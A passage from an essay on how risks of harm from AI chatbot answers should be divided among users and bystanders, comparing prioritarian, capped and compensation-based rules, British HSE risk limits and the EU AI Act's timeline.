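If all 1,000 users start equally well off and a harm would reduce each user's well-being by the same amount, the three policies in the running example are equally good on a single day to a prioritarian who judges final outcomes, as Adler and Sanchirico recommend. The expected sum of priority-weighted well-being then depends only on the expected number of harms, which is one under the even, few-users and rare-day policies. The ten exposed users get priority only if they were worse off to begin with or have become worse off through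 repeated harms.

Seriously ill users are probably worse off to begin with, so the rule gives extra weight to harming them and to helping them. It can also override their own interests. Suppose a vulnerable user has a well-being of 160, a frank answer would raise it by 4, and a harm would lower it by 150. A 0.02 risk of that harm lowers expected well-being by 3, so the frank answer gives the user an expected gain of 1. But if g is the square root, the safe answer scores 12.65 and the frank one 12.62, so a prioritarian developer would withhold the frank answer even though the choice affects no one else. Applying g to each person's expected well-being avoids this result but brings back the difficulties of judging fairness ex ante.

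### Risk in return for benefit

People who gain more from a system could carry more of its risk:

pᵢ = k × bᵢ

Here bᵢ is person i's own benefit, and k is the same for everyone. The two-group example shows that exact proportion may be impossible, because each unit of reward carries a risk of 0.01 for an ordinary user and 0.005 for a vulnerable one, however often they get the permissive answer. A ceiling, pᵢ ≤ k × bᵢ, is more practical. If a harm is as bad as losing 150 units of reward, setting k at 1/150, or about 0.0067, means nobody's risk outweighs their own benefit. The vulnerable users are within this ceiling, but the ordinary users exceed it.

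The ceiling prevents a developer from endangering one person purely for another's gain. Hansson considers a version of it and finds it too strict. A stranger's driving endangers you and does nothing for you, so the rule would ban cars and most other technology. The ceiling can also be too lax, because desperate people gain a lot from almost any help, so it allows a developer to impose the greatest risks on those with the fewest alternatives.

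Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people and looks for the conditions that override it. Drivers endanger one another, but each gains from being allowed to drive, so they can fairly exchange the same kind of risk. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. For example, you may live beside a factory whose product you never use, while some of its customers live beside a factory that makes something you do use.

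Hansson argues that mutual advantage is still not enough. If one class does all the dangerous work, the people in that class might be only slightly better off than they would be outside society, while the other class lives in comfort. He therefore allows a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits the person exposed.

Under this rule, a developer would have to show that everyone at risk receives a fair share of the benefits. Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and its main gap is that the boundary of the "system" is undefined. The rule could allow almost any risk if a chatbot company may count everything that AI does for society, but hardly any risk to outsiders if the company may count only the benefits of its own chatbot.

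### A cap with the least harm beneath it

The last rule combines a guarantee for each person with a concern for the total:

minimise Σ pᵢ, subject to pᵢ ≤ c for everyone and total reward ≥ 22

For any cap c between 0.002 and 0.011, the lowest possible total in the two-group example is 0.22 − 10c.

| Rule, at a total reward of 22 | Ordinary user's risk | Vulnerable user's risk | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
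| Least total harm | 0 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| Cap of 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Cap of 0.005 | 0.0013 | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| Equal risk, or maximin | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.20 |

Compared with minimizing total harm, a cap of 0.005 removes 0.06 expected harms from the vulnerable group and adds 0.12 to the ordinary group. The best reason to use a cap is that a developer can see this tradeoff and decide whether the protection is worth the added harm.

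But the formula does not determine where the cap should be, and wherever it is set, minimising the total pushes the ten vulnerable users up to it. The rule also treats a risk that someone runs for their own benefit the same as one they run for somebody else's.

### Who receives the reward

That omission can reverse the conclusion. In the earlier example, the harm budget is 0.2 and no reward is required. If a harm is again valued at 150 units, each of the ten vulnerable users has a risk of 0.02 under the average limit, for an expected harm of 3 units. If the developer instead caps each user's risk at 0.002 and uses the full allowance, everyone has an expected harm of 0.3 units. The table shows what each user gains or loses compared with getting only safe answers.

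| | Average limit: vulnerable / ordinary | Equal caps, used up: vulnerable / ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Reward goes to the person exposed | +1 / 0 | +0.1 / −0.1 |
| Reward goes to the company | −3 / 0 | −0.3 / −0.3 |

When users receive the reward themselves, the average limit is better for both groups. Equal caps deprive the vulnerable users of most of the answers they need, and give ordinary users answers that aren't worth the risk. (A cap doesn't oblige anyone to use it up, so a sensible developer would give the ordinary users only safe answers.)

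When the company receives the reward, users lose 30 units in total under either arrangement. The average limit puts that whole loss on ten sick people for the company's profit, while equal caps spread it across a hundred people. If maximin is applied to each user's net gain instead of risk, its result changes in the same way, from the average limit when users benefit to equal caps when the company does.

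These results hold if a harm is valued anywhere between 100 and 200 units, the two groups' rewards per unit of harm, but the size of the gains and losses depends on the value chosen.

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends starting with such differences. The analyst sorts the people concerned by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or decide about it, then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. A patient who chooses a frank answer for her own benefit has all three roles. In the company's version of the example, the users are only exposed, while the company decides and benefits.

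Consent can turn a person who is merely exposed to a risk into someone who decides whether to take it. Hansson doubts that consent can justify risks across a whole society, because anyone could veto anyone else's car or coal fire. Hypothetical consent does not help much either, since people have different attitudes to risk. Consent is more practical for a chatbot than for city traffic, because the chatbot can ask each user. If users who receive the reward themselves all understood the risk, the vulnerable ones would accept the frank answers and the ordinary ones would decline them. Their free choices would then produce the same division that looked so unequal under the average limit.

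But some users choose badly. The gameable users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues gave good ratings to encouragement that harmed them. Agreement also counts for less when refusing is hard. A patient who cannot see anyone for three weeks has less of a real choice than one who could easily ask a pharmacist, and may accept a bad option because every alternative is worse. Adler and Sanchirico raise a similar doubt about whether agreement settles the matter when residents accept payment to live near a toxic waste site.

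Bystanders usually get no benefit from a risk, have no say in it and cannot avoid it. Suppose each vulnerable user who gets a frank answer might drive after taking the wrong dose, which puts one other motorist at a risk of 0.001. The user still gains 1 on average, and the motorist loses 0.15. Adding up gains and losses would let the answers continue. Counting the motorists, however, raises the total harm to 0.21, so the system would have to withhold about one answer in twenty to stay within its budget. A cap of 0.002 on each person would not protect the motorists, while the benefit ceiling would forbid the answers entirely. Under Hansson's rule, the result would depend on whether the motorists get a fair return from the wider system, such as by using the chatbot too. A stricter cap for bystanders than for users is a reasonable compromise, and British safety regulators have used something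 like it for decades.

### How British regulators combine the rules

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace and industrial safety in Britain. Its risk limits go back to a 1986 inquiry report on the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to HSE, the report recommended guidelines on tolerable risks to individuals and to society. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out the general approach.

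The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes three kinds of criteria: rights to a minimum level of protection, comparisons of costs and benefits, and use of the best available technology. Its framework uses all three because HSE found problems with each on its own. Strict rights can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, cost-benefit comparisons put no upper limit on anyone's risk, and a rule requiring the best technology could require a furniture factory to be as clean as a medicines plant.

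| Risk of death per year | HSE's judgement |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | unacceptable for any but fairly exceptional groups |
| Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | unacceptable |
| Between these limits and 1 in a million | tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | broadly acceptable |
| Above 1 in 5,000 for an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more | intolerable |

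The limit for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society" is ten times as strict as the limit for workers, who receive wages. HSE describes all these figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense.

The separate test for large accidents is necessary because limits on individual risk don't account for whether people would die together. Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant and each has a 1 in 20,000 risk of being killed by it each year, well within the public limit. If their risks are independent, 50 deaths in a year are practically impossible. If the whole risk comes from one explosion that would kill them all, there is a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of 1,000 deaths. This passes the test for 50 deaths, but HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, extends the test by assuming that an accident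 with twenty times as many deaths must be twenty times rarer. The limit for 1,000 deaths is then 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant's risk is five times that.

Even a company within the limits must keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to the same guidance, it must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so a measure that costs £5 million per death prevented costs about 3 times its benefit. The guidance suggests the acceptable ratio should rise with the existing risk, perhaps to 10 near the intolerable limit. The company might therefore have to pay for the measure if it protects people near that limit, but not if it protects people who are already fairly safe.

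British practice thus resembles a cap on each person's risk, with further reductions in harm below the cap and some priority for those most at risk. Inspectors could also demand a higher ratio near hospitals or large numbers of children or elderly people, who are harder to evacuate and may be more easily hurt. But the guidance gave more force to individual limits than to the test for large accidents. HSE told inspectors not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, and asked companies to make cheap improvements voluntarily. HSE has since withdrawn the guidance, so it is evidence only of past practice.

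HSE also recognised that a low average risk can hide a high risk to a few people. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from domestic gas was 1 in 1,510,000 across the population, below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords skipped safety checks on gas heaters, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average. If one person in a thousand had borne all the risk, that person's yearly chance of death would have been 1 in 1,510, far above the public limit.

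### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act is less exact. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, according to Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*. The definition does not address how harm is divided among people. Article 9, in the text published by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, requires providers to test high-risk systems against "probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's purpose, but it does not set the numbers.

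Other provisions do address who is affected. Providers must consider people under 18 and vulnerable groups (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 9*). Public bodies, private providers of public services and certain other users of high-risk systems must name the categories of people likely to be affected, describe the specific risks to them and plan what to do if harm occurs, including how to handle complaints (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 27*).

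Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The table shows the position in early December 2026, based on the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October.

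| Provision | Applies |
|---|---|
| Definition of risk | since 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities | since 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without consent | since 2 December 2026 |
| Duty to consider under-18s and vulnerable groups | from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Duty to name affected categories and their risks | from 2 December 2027 |

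The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the banned practices as a clear threat to people's safety, livelihoods and rights. The new ban protects bystanders in particular, since the person in the image may never have used the system. The official text on EUR-Lex requires that person's explicit consent, so no benefit to the user can make up for a lack of consent.

The postponed duties are weaker. Providers may consider the risks to children, and deployers may describe them, yet still leave those risks higher than everyone else's, because neither article limits the risks or how far they may exceed other people's. The duties also cover only high-risk systems, which the Act identifies largely by use, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications. A general chatbot that people ask about their medication would usually fall outside them. Naming categories also would not protect the ten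 people under the few-users policy if they share no recorded characteristic.

The amending law makes group limits easier to apply. It allows developers to process sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases and other data will not do. Developers must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The law permits but does not require such checks for systems that are not high-risk.

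### What compensation can repair

If a rule leaves some people with more than their fair share of risk, the developer might compensate them. Full compensation, as the philosopher Robert Nozick defined it, leaves a person no worse off than if the harmful act had never happened.

In the company's version of the two-group example, full compensation would cost 150 units per harm. Under the average limit, the company earns 40 and pays out 30 on average, so it can compensate every loss and keep 10. If it causes as much harm as equal caps allow, it earns 22 and owes the same 30. Of these two divisions, the company can afford full compensation only under the average limit, which looked worse for the vulnerable users.

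But compensation does not change who gets hurt. A company that pays 150 for each harm has the same incentives as a system trained with a multiplier of 150, so it gives permissive answers only to the ten vulnerable users. Compensation also depends on victims claiming it. If only half of them do, the average payment falls to 75 per harm, and the company profits from giving permissive answers to ordinary users as well. Without a harm budget, it would give them to everyone, and expected harm would rise from 0.2 to 1.1.

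Some harms can't be repaired, and Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives death as the obvious case. Paying compensation doesn't make every act permissible either. It would be wrong to point a six-chambered gun loaded with five bullets at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, even if you paid in full for any wound.

It may also be impossible to tell who the victims are. Hansson imagines 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that raises the frequency of leukaemia from 1 to 1.5 percent. The chemical caused about five of the fifteen cases, but nobody can tell which five. A court could give each patient a third of full compensation, which would cost the right amount but underpay the real victims and overpay the others. If another chemical raises the frequency of lung cancer from 10 to 10.5 percent, it also causes five cases, but these can't be detected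 against the random variation in about a hundred others. Harm from a chatbot could be just as hard to trace, for instance when a lonely user becomes more withdrawn. The company could then compensate every victim only by paying everyone exposed.

### Why ex ante contractualism struggles to require it

Paying everyone for the risk is different from paying the injured for their injuries. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists, who judge a policy by each person's prospects, cannot explain why a company must pay the injured, even when they are easy to find.

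His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. Ten million people are in his position, and each has a one in a million chance of serious injury from falling aircraft parts. Jeb loses an arm. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for such an injury. The airlines could promise that sum to anyone injured, or pay all ten million people 50 cents each and give the injured nothing more. Either scheme costs $5 million on average and is worth 50 cents to each person beforehand.

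Ex ante contractualists can explain why Jeb is owed something, because compensation improves his prospects. But if he is neutral about risk, they have no reason to prefer the $500,000 to the 50 cents, and they would have to prefer a payment of $1 to both. Endörfer calls it callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that he is owed nothing beyond his dollar.

A defender could reply that we have a general duty to help people in serious need. Endörfer answers with a dilemma. If that duty covers only emergency care, Jeb still ends up far worse off than he needed to be. If it requires as much as $500,000 in help, ex post contractualists could accept air travel too, since the injured would no longer have a strong complaint. Ex ante contractualism would then lose its main advantage, that it permits ordinary activities ex post contractualism seems to forbid.

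The more promising reply is that most people dislike risk and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer responds that a larger payment in advance would persuade them, and mentions $10,000, but far less would be enough. Under logarithmic utility, a standard measure of risk aversion, someone with $1 million who stands to lose the equivalent of half of it would accept about 69 cents.

But this response is weaker than it looks. Paying everyone 69 cents costs $6.9 million. For the same average cost, the airlines could pay each of the ten expected victims $500,000 and still give everyone 19 cents, which people who dislike risk would prefer. An ex ante contractualist can therefore reject the larger advance payment without adding up people's costs, which Endörfer rightly says contractualists may not do.

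The reply works only if people dislike risk and money can still help them after the injury, so it doesn't apply to someone who dies. It also gives an odd reason for helping Jeb. He would receive the $500,000 because people under flight paths prefer that scheme before anyone is hurt. Most of us would say he should receive it because he lost his arm.
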